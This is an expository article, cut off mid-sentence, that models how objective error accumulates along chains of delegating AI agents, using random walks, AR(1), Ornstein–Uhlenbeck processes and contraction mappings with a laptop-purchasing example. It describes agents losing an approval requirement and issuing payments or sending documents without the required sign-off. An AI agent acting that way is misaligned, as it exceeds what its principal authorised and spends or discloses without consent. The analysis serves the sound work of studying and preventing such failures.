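# When Re-anchoring to the Original Objective Keeps Delegation Error Bounded

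## Delegation chains and how error in an objective accumulates

A delegation chain is a sequence of agents in which each agent gives the next a task derived from the one it received. In current AI systems, the agents are mostly language models that can call tools, for instance to search a database, edit a file or place an order. The first agent reads what a person wants, divides the work and writes instructions for other agents, which may divide and delegate their share too. Each restatement can shift the objective a little. When each agent works only from the latest restatement, these shifts can add up as the chain gets longer, and the last agent may pursue something the person never wanted. *Re-anchoring* means correcting an agent's objective, or an action it is about to take, by comparing it with the source of the task rather than with the last restatement. Re-anchoring keeps the accumulated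 error bounded however long the chain is, but only under some conditions.

### Layers, handoffs and briefs

An agent's *layer* is its position in the chain, counted from the person at layer 0. The agent that reads the person's message is at layer 1, and so on. A *handoff* passes a task from one layer to the next, and the *brief* is the statement of the task that the lower layer receives. The *source objective* is what the person wants done, and the *original request* is the text in which the person first stated it. The two can differ because people leave things out.

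*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of such a system. One agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and briefs several subagents. Another agent, the merger, turns their proposals into a single decision, such as a payment schedule. Each agent then works with less text, and a company can specialise, audit or replace it separately. The drawback is that the user's requirements pass through several messages written by models, and a model may drop or change a requirement in any of them. The paper distinguishes tampering, in which someone alters a requirement on purpose, from loss, which needs no adversary and is how error accumulates along a chain.

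According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its model Claude, a subagent normally starts with none of its parent's conversation, and the parent passes it only a prompt. If the parent leaves a decision out of that prompt, the subagent has to work without it. Subagents can start their own subagents, so one request can grow into a tree.

Most delegation trees are probably shallow. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, gives a default nesting depth of 1, with the main session at depth 0. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, gives a default of 5. An objective can still be restated more times than there are agents, because some systems also compress messages between agents.

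### A purchasing request

Suppose an office manager writes to a purchasing agent: "Find us forty laptops. Reliability matters more than price, within reason. Buy nothing before I approve." The purchasing agent, at layer 1, asks a sourcing agent at layer 2 to compare suppliers. The sourcing agent briefs an ordering agent at layer 3, which negotiates and has access to the company's payment account.

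A layer can give cost too much or too little weight against reliability, and the error can be small or large. Suppose the manager would pay up to 100 dollars more per laptop for a model that breaks down half as often. The request has the words "within reason" in place of that figure, so each layer has to act on some figure of its own.

At layer 3, the approval requirement either stops a purchase or does not. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 600 test tasks for multi-agent systems, includes a task with almost the same structure. The agents must validate pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but they must not issue any payments before the user approves. The tool that issues payments is available alongside the tools they need for the preparation. Xu and colleagues grade the constraint at each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent.

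An example from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, suggests that a weakened requirement should count as lost, not as partly kept. A reviewing agent notes that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document to a vendor. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and requests the send anyway. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of failure *constraint drift*, in which a safety-critical constraint no longer governs what agents do, even if its words survive in a prompt or a summary. So if the ordering agent's brief reads "approval to follow", the manager's requirement has been lost, even though a search for "approval" would still find the word.

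### Delegation error without correction

The *delegation error* $e_k$ is the difference between the objective that layer $k$ pursues and the source objective. In the graded part of the example, the error is a number. If the ordering agent acts as though the manager would pay 112 dollars extra for the more reliable laptop, then $e_3 = 12$ dollars. The error in the approval requirement has only two possible values, because the requirement is either present or lost.

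Error can arise even when every agent is loyal. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare delegation between AI agents with agency costs in economics, the losses that follow when an agent decides differently from how its principal would have decided. In the classical theory, the agent has interests of its own. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that artificial agents diverge from their principals even without such interests, because nobody can write an objective down completely, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal observes results rather than the reasoning behind them. The phrase "within reason" is an example of an incomplete objective.

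The simplest model of accumulation lets each layer take over the error of the layer above and add a new one:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + w_k, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Here $w_k$ is the error that layer $k+1$ makes in reading its brief. Assume that these errors average zero, that they are independent of each other, and that all have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the *interpretation noise*. Writing out the recursion gives

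$$e_k = w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_{k-1}.$$

The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, so $e_k$ has variance $k\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. If each layer typically misjudges the manager's premium by 10 dollars ($\sigma = 10$), the typical accumulated error is about 32 dollars at layer 10 and 100 dollars at layer 100, which is as large as the premium.

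This process is a random walk. Its average error is zero at every depth because mistakes cancel out over many chains, but that average can mislead, since the manager gets the laptops from just one chain. Nothing in the model corrects a chain that has strayed, and a later error is as likely to add to an earlier one as to undo it.

The growth is slow, however. Doubling the standard deviation takes four times the depth. Over five handoffs it is only 2.2 times the noise of a single layer, so at the depths that products allow by default, independent errors should do limited harm unless each of them is already large. (A chain of 100 layers is for the present mostly a way to make the trend visible.)

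Errors that are not independent, or do not average zero, are more worrying. Suppose that every layer leans towards the cheaper option by an amount $b$, perhaps because a price fits into a comparison table more easily than reliability does. The average error is then $kb$, which grows in proportion to depth and eventually overtakes the random part. Correlation has a similar effect. If any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

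$$k\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)\rho].$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.4 at layer 10 and 33 at layer 100, compared with 3.2 and 10 for independent errors. Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that models of the same family often share systematic biases, so a chain that uses one model at every layer is likely to have correlated errors.

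### A requirement that disappears

For the approval requirement the corresponding model is a probability of loss. Let each handoff lose the requirement with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and suppose that no later layer ever recovers it. The requirement survives one handoff with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and all of the first $k$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The probability that it has gone after $k$ handoffs is therefore

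$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.03$ this is 14.1% after 5 handoffs and 26.3% after 10. It passes 50% at the 23rd handoff and 95% at the 99th. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the formula, with the same $\varepsilon$, to a chain that runs from user to orchestrator to specialist to tool. They present it as a conceptual model and chose the 3% for illustration.

Measured rates of loss vary too much for any single value to be typical. Sun and colleagues gave agents tasks in which a missing approval or similar condition blocked an action, confirmed that a reviewing agent had recognised the block, and then varied how the handoff described it. Their comparisons included several compression procedures, each with 48 runs. When the handoff stated the block directly, the block survived in every run. A light summary weakened or lost it in 25% of runs, and what they call a normal handoff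 did so in all runs. The tasks were synthetic, and the procedures differed in framing and format as well as length, so the percentages should not be read as values of $\varepsilon$ for real systems. They do show that the way an agent writes the brief can change the rate of loss at a handoff from 0% to 100%.

Different parts of a message are also lost at different rates. *EAIR* (2026), an analysis of interaction risks in companies' multi-agent systems, reports that 137 of 146 assessed summaries (93.8%) dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty at the first handoff, while drift in the scope of the task stayed between 0 and 3.3% across handoffs. Someone who checked only scope would have judged these handoffs nearly faultless. In the purchasing example, "forty laptops" may well survive every handoff while "within reason" disappears at the first. It therefore makes more sense to give each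 requirement its own $\varepsilon$ than to measure the share of the whole objective that survives.

Maloyan derives the same formula for a chain of agents under attack, with $\varepsilon$ as the probability that one agent returns a wrong result, and states that the equality requires independent errors, the same error rate for every agent, and no compensation by later agents for earlier mistakes. If the rates differ, the chance that no agent errs is the product of each agent's chance of being correct. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that none occurs is at least as high as under independence, so the formula can overstate the loss. Shared biases widen the spread of a graded error, but they can make the loss of a yes-or-no requirement less likely because the failures are concentrated in fewer chains.

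The most important condition here is that later agents cannot compensate for earlier mistakes. If they can, the formula gives only an upper limit on the probability of failure. Re-anchoring is one form of compensation. For example, an ordering agent whose brief omits the approval clause can still find it by opening the manager's message before paying. The loss is then no longer permanent, so the probability that the requirement is missing can level off well below 1 instead of climbing towards it. For the graded error, re-anchoring pulls the error towards zero at each layer, and if the pull is steady enough, the distribution of the error stabilises as depth grows.

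### Three meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that the variance of the error stays below a single fixed ceiling at every depth. The random walk is not bounded in this sense, because its variance at layer $k$ is $k\sigma^2$, which is finite at any given layer but exceeds any ceiling if the chain is long enough. A bound on the variance limits the typical error but still allows rare large ones. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about one chain in 370 will still be off by more than 6.

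In a stricter sense, bounded error means that no chain is ever off by more than some fixed amount. That requires a limit on the new error a single layer can add, which is hard to guarantee with a language model because it may occasionally misread a brief altogether. People still want this worst-case limit for some requirements. The manager can accept a premium that is usually about right, but a low average rate of unapproved purchases is less reassuring once the company has paid for forty laptops without approval.

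An error can also be "bounded" for the trivial reason that its measure has a maximum. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the loss probability above is bounded even as it climbs to near certainty. The same applies to the similarity between two texts scored from 0 to 1, or to the manager's preference expressed as percentage weights for cost and reliability. Near the end of such a scale, a curve flattens because there is little left to lose, which is easy to mistake on a graph for an error that correction has stabilised.

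Unless the text specifies otherwise, "bounded" below has the first meaning, a ceiling on the variance that holds at every depth.

### Who sees what

Whether a layer can correct inherited error depends on what it can compare its task with. In the simplest arrangement, a layer sees only its brief. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how delegation affects harmful requests, describes this arrangement formally. A principal agent receives a task $x$ and issues an instruction $d$, and the subordinate sees $d$ but neither $x$ nor the principal's reasoning. If the principal forwards $x$ unchanged, the only new error comes from the subordinate's reading of it. If $d$ differs from $x$, the subordinate cannot notice the difference because it has nothing to compare $d$ with. Both models of accumulation above describe this arrangement.

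Alternatively, each layer receives its brief and can also consult the original request. Anthropic offers a version of this with what it calls a fork, a subagent that copies the conversation so far instead of starting fresh. A fork of the purchasing agent would have access to the manager's own words. A fork of the sourcing agent would presumably copy a conversation that began with a brief, so forking provides the original request only near the top of the chain. Xu and colleagues test a stricter variant, in which the system compares every pending action with the original request. They compare this variant with a rival design that passes a statement of permissions down the chain.

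In the third arrangement, the lower layers keep their briefs and a higher layer checks the plan or the result. How much this *upward check* can catch depends on what the lower layer reports and what standard the higher layer uses. In Anthropic's system, only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, without the steps that led to it, so the parent may not see that an order was placed too early. If the sourcing agent compares the ordering agent's plan with the brief that the sourcing agent wrote, and that brief already lacked the approval clause, the plan will pass.

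## A constant pull toward the source: the autoregressive and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck models

A layer that can consult the original request has two guides, the request and its brief, and the simplest assumption is that it compromises between them. Write $x^*$ for the source objective (in the laptop example, a premium of 100 dollars) and $x_k$ for the objective that layer $k$ pursues. The next layer then pursues

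$$x_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_k + \lambda\,x^* + w_k.$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the source is the *pull strength*, and $w_k$ is the new layer's own random error, as before. Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides turns this into a rule for the delegation error:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_k + w_k, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

So $\lambda$ is also the fraction of the inherited error that re-anchoring removes at one layer. If the sourcing agent works with a premium of 112 dollars and $\lambda = 0.25$, the ordering agent starts from 109 dollars and then adds its own misreading. A layer that sees only its brief has $\lambda = 0$, and the rule is the random walk again.

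Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each value is a fixed multiple $\phi$ of the previous value plus fresh noise, and here $\phi = 1-\lambda$. Penn State's *Time Series Basics* fits the model to 99 yearly counts of large earthquakes and finds $\phi \approx 0.54$, which means that a little under half of any year's departure from the average disappears by the next year. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar recurrence to describe long conversations with language models, but its $\lambda$ is the share of a deviation that persists, which is $1-\lambda$ in the notation used here.

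Sociologists had modeled a person's opinion as a compromise between what the person hears and the person's initial opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, model a group whose members revise their opinions period by period. Each new opinion depends on the group's opinions in the previous period, with weight $\alpha$, and on the outside conditions that formed the first opinions, with weight $\beta$, often set to $1-\alpha$. *Friedkin–Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks* (2026) calls a person's openness to the others susceptibility. In the same sense, $1-\lambda$ is a layer's susceptibility to its brief.

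The analogy is imperfect because people in a group start from different opinions, and attachment to those opinions can keep them from ever agreeing, whereas re-anchoring ties every layer of a delegation chain to the same source. Friedkin and Johnsen also assume that opinions have no random component. Under their equation, a chain that began at the source objective would never leave it, so the noise has to come from the autoregressive model.

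### The variance at each layer

Substituting the recursion into itself shows what happens to old errors:

$$e_1 = w_0, \qquad e_2 = (1-\lambda)w_0 + w_1, \qquad e_3 = (1-\lambda)^2 w_0 + (1-\lambda)w_1 + w_2.$$

TU Delft's *Autoregressive process* unrolls a general AR(1) series in the same way. Each error is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ at every later layer. After ten layers, 35% of an error remains if $\lambda = 0.1$, and 0.1% remains if $\lambda = 0.5$. In the random walk, all of it would remain.

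Because the errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_k) = \sigma^2\left[1 + (1-\lambda)^2 + \dots + (1-\lambda)^{2(k-1)}\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^{2k}}{1-(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

The denominator simplifies to $\lambda(2-\lambda)$. If $1-\lambda$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, which is the condition $0 < \lambda < 2$, the power in the numerator goes to zero as $k$ grows, and

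$$\mathrm{Var}(e_k) \to \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\lambda)}.$$

The variance does not exceed this limit at any depth. The distribution that the error approaches is called the *stationary error*.

Penn State derives the limit faster by assuming that the variance $v$ is the same at successive steps. Then $v = (1-\lambda)^2 v + \sigma^2$, and solving for $v$ gives the formula. The shortcut is a good check, but it assumes that a limit exists. For $\lambda = 0$ the equation becomes $v = v + \sigma^2$, which has no solution, and for $\lambda$ above 2 the solution is a negative variance.

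The table gives the standard deviation of the delegation error when one layer's noise is $\sigma = 1$. The last column is an approximation for weak pulls.

| Pull strength $\lambda$ | Layer 3 | Layer 10 | Limit | $\sigma/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.57 | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
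| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In a very deep chain, even a weak pull makes a large difference. A layer that removes only 5% of the error it inherits keeps the standard deviation below 3.20, a value that the random walk passes at layer 11. Strengthening the pull has diminishing returns, since doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the limit by 0.91, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 0.15. Limiting the standard deviation to twice one layer's noise requires $\lambda \approx 0.134$. In the laptop example, with 10 dollars of noise per layer, removing about an eighth of the inherited error at each layer would hold the typical error at 20 dollars, however long the chain.

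For weak pulls, $2-\lambda$ is close to 2, so the limiting variance is close to $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. The remaining error then depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the pull strength. Halving the noise's standard deviation reduces the limiting variance as much as quadrupling the pull. The approximation understates the true variance by a fraction $\lambda/2$, which is 5% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 12.5% at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 50% at $\lambda = 1$. It works well up to about $\lambda = 0.1$ and poorly above $\lambda = 0.25$.

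### Why a full pull leaves some error

With $\lambda = 1$, the recursion becomes $e_{k+1} = w_k$. The layer works directly from the source, so it discards the inherited error and is left only with its own. For example, an ordering agent that reads the manager's message instead of its brief can still misjudge what figure "within reason" means.

This floor exists because the correction acts on the inherited error before the layer adds its own. If the correction came afterwards, the rule would be $e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)(e_k + w_k)$, every limit in the table would be multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and a full pull ($\lambda = 1$) would leave no error. But whoever makes the later correction can also misinterpret the source, so a floor of zero seems too optimistic for language models.

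The latest layer's own noise contributes a share $\lambda(2-\lambda)$ of the stationary variance, and the rest is inherited from earlier layers. At a pull of 0.1 that share is 19%, so replacing the last agent in a long chain with a more careful reader would reduce the error only a little. The same replacement would remove most of the error at a pull of 0.5, where the share is 75%.

### Overcorrection

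With a pull strength above 1, a layer corrects by more than the error it inherited. Suppose the brief implies a premium 12 dollars too high and $\lambda = 1.5$. The layer takes off 18 dollars and ends 6 too low, and without new noise the next layer would end 3 too high. A language model might overcorrect a brief that was too generous by writing "keep costs down" into its own brief more firmly than the manager would have wanted. Penn State shows the pattern for a negative $\phi$, where the correlations between values alternate in sign as they shrink.

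Moderate overcorrection still keeps the error bounded. The limit depends on $(1-\lambda)^2$, so pulls of 0.5 and 1.5 both give a standard deviation of 1.15. At $\lambda = 2$, a layer turns an error of 12 dollars too much into one of 12 dollars too little, and the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ per layer, as in the random walk. (The series only preserves earlier values at $\phi = 1$ and $\phi = -1$, although TU Delft says it amplifies them and therefore explodes.) Above 2, each correction makes the error larger. Strengthening the pull therefore helps only up to $\lambda = 1$.

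### Shallow chains

Each layer multiplies the gap between the variance and its limit by $(1-\lambda)^2$, so the gap falls to about 37% of its initial size after roughly $1/(2\lambda)$ layers. For $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 5 layers, and the standard deviation has then reached 81% of its limit. The variance takes 15 layers to come within 5% of its limit.

Textbooks tend to skip this phase because they study series that have already settled. TU Delft, for example, gives the first value of the series the full stationary variance. A delegation chain, however, starts with no error, since the person at layer 0 knows what they want. Yu (2025), in *Explore Interesting Properties of AR(1)*, points out that $|\phi| < 1$ alone does not make a series stationary. If the series starts from a single noise term, its variance is a finite sum that depends on how many steps have passed.

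At layer 3, a pull of 0.1 lowers the standard deviation by only 9%, from 1.73 to 1.57, because there is little error to correct so early. Layer 3 inherits just two errors, one from each earlier layer, and the older one has already been slightly reduced. Even a full pull could only lower the standard deviation to 1. Cutting each layer's interpretation noise by 10% would lower the standard deviation by 10% at every depth, which is slightly more than the weak pull achieves at layer 3.

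Clear briefs therefore probably matter more than a weak pull in the chains that products build by default. A strong pull is still worth having. Over five handoffs, a pull of 0.1 lowers the standard deviation from 2.24 to 1.85, and a pull of 0.5 lowers it to 1.15. Even if the error would stay bounded at any depth, it can be unacceptable in a chain of three layers, because the limit is never smaller than one layer's noise, which may already be too large.

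### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

A continuous-time version of the same balance between noise and correction appears in physics. In *On the Theory of the Brownian Motion*, Uhlenbeck and Ornstein (1930) studied a small particle in a fluid. Friction slows the particle in proportion to its velocity, while collisions with molecules give it random kicks. They showed that if the particle starts with velocity $u_0$, its velocity $u$ at time $t$ is normally distributed around $u_0 e^{-\beta t}$, where $\beta$ is the friction coefficient divided by the mass. The influence of the starting velocity therefore fades exponentially, as the influence of an early misreading does under re-anchoring.

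In modern notation the process is

$$dX = -\theta X\,dt + s\,dW.$$

For delegation, $X$ is the error, $t$ is depth measured in layers, $\theta$ is the rate of the pull and $s$ is the intensity of the noise. $W$ is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, whose variance grows by 1 per unit of $t$. The pull reduces the variance $v$ of $X$ at the rate $2\theta v$ and the noise adds to it at the rate $s^2$, so

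$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\theta v + s^2.$$

The two effects balance at $v = s^2/(2\theta)$. The final size of the error depends only on the ratio of $s^2$ to $\theta$, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, although the process then settles in half the time.

To match this with the chain, let one layer correspond to one unit of $t$. An error left alone shrinks by the factor $e^{-\theta}$ over a layer, so the match requires

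$$1-\lambda = e^{-\theta}.$$

A pull strength of 0.1 corresponds to $\theta = 0.105$, and one of 0.5 to $\theta = 0.693$. The noise that builds up over one layer has variance

$$\sigma^2 = s^2\,\frac{1-e^{-2\theta}}{2\theta},$$

which is a little less than $s^2$ because the pull already acts on each disturbance as it arrives. Solving for $s^2/(2\theta)$ gives $\sigma^2/(1-e^{-2\theta})$, and since $e^{-2\theta} = (1-\lambda)^2$, this equals $\sigma^2/[\lambda(2-\lambda)]$. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process observed once per layer is therefore exactly an AR(1) process, not merely close to one.

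The match works only for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, because $e^{-\theta}$ is always positive. A continuous pull weakens as the error shrinks, so it cannot overshoot. Overcorrection requires discrete steps, in which a layer makes one adjustment and cannot revise it. Since handoffs are discrete, the autoregressive form usually suits a delegation chain better.

Uhlenbeck and Ornstein also calculated the particle's displacement. The velocity of a free particle settles into a stable distribution, but its displacement, which adds up all the past velocities, keeps spreading. Similarly, if a company's agents spend money at every layer, each layer's error may stay within its ceiling while the total misspent by the whole chain grows with depth.

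### A constant lean

So far each layer's errors have averaged zero. Now let every layer also lean by the same amount $b$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_k + b + w_k.$$

Taking averages gives $m_{k+1} = (1-\lambda)m_k + b$ for the mean error $m_k$, which settles where $m = (1-\lambda)m + b$. The result is a lasting offset of

$$m = \frac{b}{\lambda}.$$

Penn State gives the same mean as $\delta/(1-\phi)$, where $\delta$ is the constant. The variance does not change. The error is still bounded, but it varies around the wrong value.

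In the laptop example, suppose each layer sets the premium 5 dollars too low. Without re-anchoring, the average premium would reach zero at layer 20. With a pull of 0.1, the average settles at 50 dollars, half of what the manager would pay, and individual chains vary around it with a standard deviation of about 23 dollars. With a pull of 0.25, the average settles 20 dollars below what the manager would pay. With a full pull, it is only 5 dollars below, because only the latest layer's bias remains.

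A lean can dominate the error even when it is hard to detect by testing any one layer. The offset exceeds the limiting standard deviation once the lean $b$ is larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10 dollars of noise per layer, this threshold is 2.3 dollars. A tester would need roughly 75 independent readings by a single layer to distinguish a lean of that size from zero by two standard errors.

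However, re-anchoring is more effective against a lean than against noise. Doubling a weak pull halves the offset but reduces the random part by only about 30%. The offset also takes longer to build up, about $1/\lambda$ layers compared with $1/(2\lambda)$ for the random part. At layer 3, a pull of 0.1 has reduced the accumulated lean only from 15 dollars to 13.6, so a weak pull gives a shallow chain little protection against a lean either.

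### Requirements that a layer can recover

A partial pull makes no sense for a yes-or-no requirement such as the manager's approval. The corresponding model keeps the loss rate $\varepsilon$ and adds a recovery rate $r$, the probability that a layer recovers a requirement that was missing from the layer above. If $p_k$ is the probability that the requirement is missing at layer $k$, then

$$p_{k+1} = (1-r)\,p_k + \varepsilon\,(1-p_k) = (1-\varepsilon-r)\,p_k + \varepsilon.$$

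This has the same form as the equation for the mean of a leaning chain, with $\varepsilon$ in place of the lean and $\varepsilon + r$ in place of the pull. When $r$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ and $r$ are not both 1, the lost share settles at

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $r = 0.3$, the limit is 9.1%. The gap to this limit shrinks by a third at each layer, so the chain approaches it quickly. The probability is 6.4% at layer 3, 8.9% at layer 10 and 9.1% at layer 100. Without recovery, the probabilities at those layers are 8.7%, 26.3% and 95%.

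A moderate recovery rate is enough when handoffs rarely lose the requirement, but not when they lose it often. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.25, the rate Sun and colleagues found for light summaries, the requirement would be missing 45% of the time with a recovery rate of 0.3. Even with $r = 1$, it would be missing 20% of the time, because each layer could lose it and only the next layer would restore it. Getting below 20% would require more faithful briefs or a check that catches a loss at the layer where it happens.

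The lost share $p_k$ also describes only one layer at a time. The probability that at least one layer in the chain lacked the requirement is still $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which approaches 1 as the chain grows. If only the last agent can pay, $p_k$ is the number that matters. But if every agent can pay, one that lacks the requirement may make the purchase before a later agent recovers it.

### What the premises exclude

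The formulas assume independent noise. Shared habits of the model used at every layer violate this assumption, though they do not remove the ceiling. If any two layers' errors have correlation $\rho \geq 0$, each error can be split into a part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ that all layers share and a part that is independent. The shared part acts like a lean of unknown size, so the limiting variance becomes

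$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{\lambda^2} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\lambda)}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation settles at 3.84. Without the pull, it would reach 33 by layer 100. With the pull and independent errors, it would settle at 2.29. Independence also means that the new error does not depend on the inherited one, which rules out a layer making larger mistakes when its brief is already garbled. Penn State assumes normally distributed noise too, but the variance formula does not need it. Normality matters only for claims about how often an error of a given size occurs.

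A second assumption is that the pull is the same at every layer. Friedkin and Johnsen start with weights that vary between periods, then hold them fixed to obtain a solution. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) treats influences that change over time. A delegation chain tolerates moderate variation, because the variance stays below $\sigma^2/[\lambda_{\min}(2-\lambda_{\min})]$ if every pull lies between some minimum $\lambda_{\min} > 0$ and 1.

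A pull that fades with depth is a different matter. Suppose layer $k$ removes the fraction $1/k$ of its inherited error, so that layer 2 removes half and layer 100 removes 1%. Every layer then corrects something, but the variance works out at

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(k+1)(2k+1)}{6k} \approx \frac{k\sigma^2}{3},$$

which has no ceiling. This could happen in a system that forwards the original request along with a growing pile of other text, if the request receives less and less attention as the pile grows. Some correction at every layer is therefore not enough to bound the error. The strength of the correction has to stay above a fixed minimum, or recover often enough.

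The pull is also linear, so a layer removes the same fraction of every error, whatever its size. Real agents may not behave this way. An agent might overlook a discrepancy of 5 dollars but question one of 80, or it might mistake a large discrepancy for a deliberate change of plan and leave it alone. The recursion covers neither case, and bounding the error for such layers requires a more general argument about how far apart two objectives remain after a layer has processed them.

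Finally, the model assumes that each layer reads the source correctly apart from its own random error. If every layer took "within reason" to mean 60 dollars, re-anchoring would draw the whole chain towards 60, and a stronger pull would only get it there sooner. The layers would agree closely, so a small spread among them is no evidence that they are pursuing what the manager wants.

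## Contraction mappings and where a chain settles

The linear pull is only one way a layer can correct an objective that has drifted. A more general test compares what a layer does with two different briefs. Suppose the purchasing agent could send the sourcing agent a brief that implies a premium of 100 dollars or one that implies 60. If the gap between the premiums the sourcing agent passes on is smaller than the original 40 dollars, and the gap between every other pair of briefs shrinks by at least the same proportion, the chain settles as it gets longer. This holds whether or not the layer's rule is linear. The test doesn't show where the chain settles, which matters more to the manager.

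### Banach's theorem

Write $T(x)$ for the objective that a layer pursues and passes on when its brief states the objective $x$, leaving out random error for now. Write $|x-y|$ for the distance between two objectives. The rule $T$ is a *contraction* if there is a number $c$ below 1, the *contraction factor*, such that

$$|T(x)-T(y)| \le c\,|x-y| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The linear pull with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is the case $c = 1-\lambda$.

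Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, an objective $z$ with $T(z) = z$, and that applying $T$ again and again leads to $z$ from any starting point. (The space of objectives has to be complete, which means roughly that it has no gaps where a limit should be. The real numbers are complete.)

The proof is short. Suppose the first handoff moves the objective by a distance $m$. The second can move it by at most $cm$, the third by at most $c^2m$, and so on. The total movement still to come after layer $k$ is therefore at most

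$$c^k m + c^{k+1} m + \dots = \frac{c^k}{1-c}\,m,$$

which goes to zero, so the objectives converge. Applying $T$ to the limit leaves it where it is, because $T$ sends objectives near the limit to later members of the same sequence, which are also near the limit. And if there were two fixed points, $T$ would leave the distance between them unchanged while also shrinking it, so the distance must be zero.

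A chain can fail to settle even if each layer brings every pair of objectives closer together. Suppose each layer turned a premium of $x$ dollars into $x + 1/x$, for $x$ of at least 1. This would reduce the distance between any two premiums, but the premium would grow without limit, reaching roughly $\sqrt{2k}$ after $k$ layers. The proportional reduction in distance approaches zero as the premiums grow, so no single $c$ below 1 works for every pair.

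### Disturbances of limited size

Now let each layer add an error $w_k$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, in dollars for the premium, and not the rate at which handoffs lose a requirement.) The distance to the fixed point then obeys

$$|x_{k+1}-z| \le c\,|x_k - z| + \varepsilon,$$

and unrolling this gives

$$|x_k - z| \le c^k|x_0 - z| + \frac{1-c^k}{1-c}\,\varepsilon.$$

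The first term goes to zero, and the second approaches $\varepsilon/(1-c)$. *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses* (Gokavarapu, Ch and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound for numerical methods that evaluate each step inexactly. It also shows by example that no factor smaller than $1/(1-c)$ works for all contractions.

The bound is a worst-case limit, the stricter of the two useful meanings of "bounded", so it is pessimistic. With $c = 0.8$ and misreadings of at most 10 dollars, a chain can end up 50 dollars from its fixed point. If the rule is linear and the misreadings are independent and spread evenly between $-10$ and $10$, the typical distance is only 9.6 dollars. A chain gets near 50 only if almost every recent layer errs by the full 10 dollars in the same direction, which amounts to a constant lean.

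Birken (2013) treats that constant case in *Termination criteria for inexact fixed point schemes*. The disturbed process still converges, but to a new fixed point, up to $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ away from the old one. It reaches the old one only if the disturbances shrink to zero. Deeper layers in a delegation chain have no obvious reason to read more carefully than earlier ones, so this condition will rarely hold.

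Birken also works out the limit for two alternating steps, each with its own factor and its own disturbance. This fits a system in which one model writes a brief and another compresses it. If the writer has factor $c_1$ and disturbance $\varepsilon_1$, and the compressor $c_2$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the limit after compression is

$$\frac{c_2\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{1-c_1c_2}.$$

The compressor's factor shrinks the writer's disturbance, but the compressor's own disturbance reaches the next layer at full size. With factors of 0.8 for the writer and 0.5 for the compressor, and 10 dollars of disturbance from each, the limit is 25 dollars. Removing the compressor's disturbance would lower the limit to 8.3 dollars, while removing the writer's would lower it only to 16.7.

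### Settling in the wrong place

Contraction does not require any layer to see the original request. Suppose every layer has its own idea of a sensible premium, 60 dollars, and moves the figure in its brief a fifth of the way towards it:

$$T(x) = 0.8x + 12.$$

This is a contraction with factor 0.8. Starting from the manager's 100 dollars, the chain passes on 92, then 85.6, then 80.5. It reaches 64.3 by layer 10 and continues towards 60. If the manager would pay only 20 dollars extra, the chain would still approach 60, because the end point of a contraction does not depend on the start. The contraction therefore removes the manager's original request along with the layers' errors. In the extreme case, a layer that ignores its brief and always orders the cheapest model has $c = 0$, and its chain settles immediately.

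A single handoff is enough to estimate how far off the end point can be. Let $d = |T(x^*) - x^*|$ be the distance by which one restatement moves the source objective $x^*$. Then

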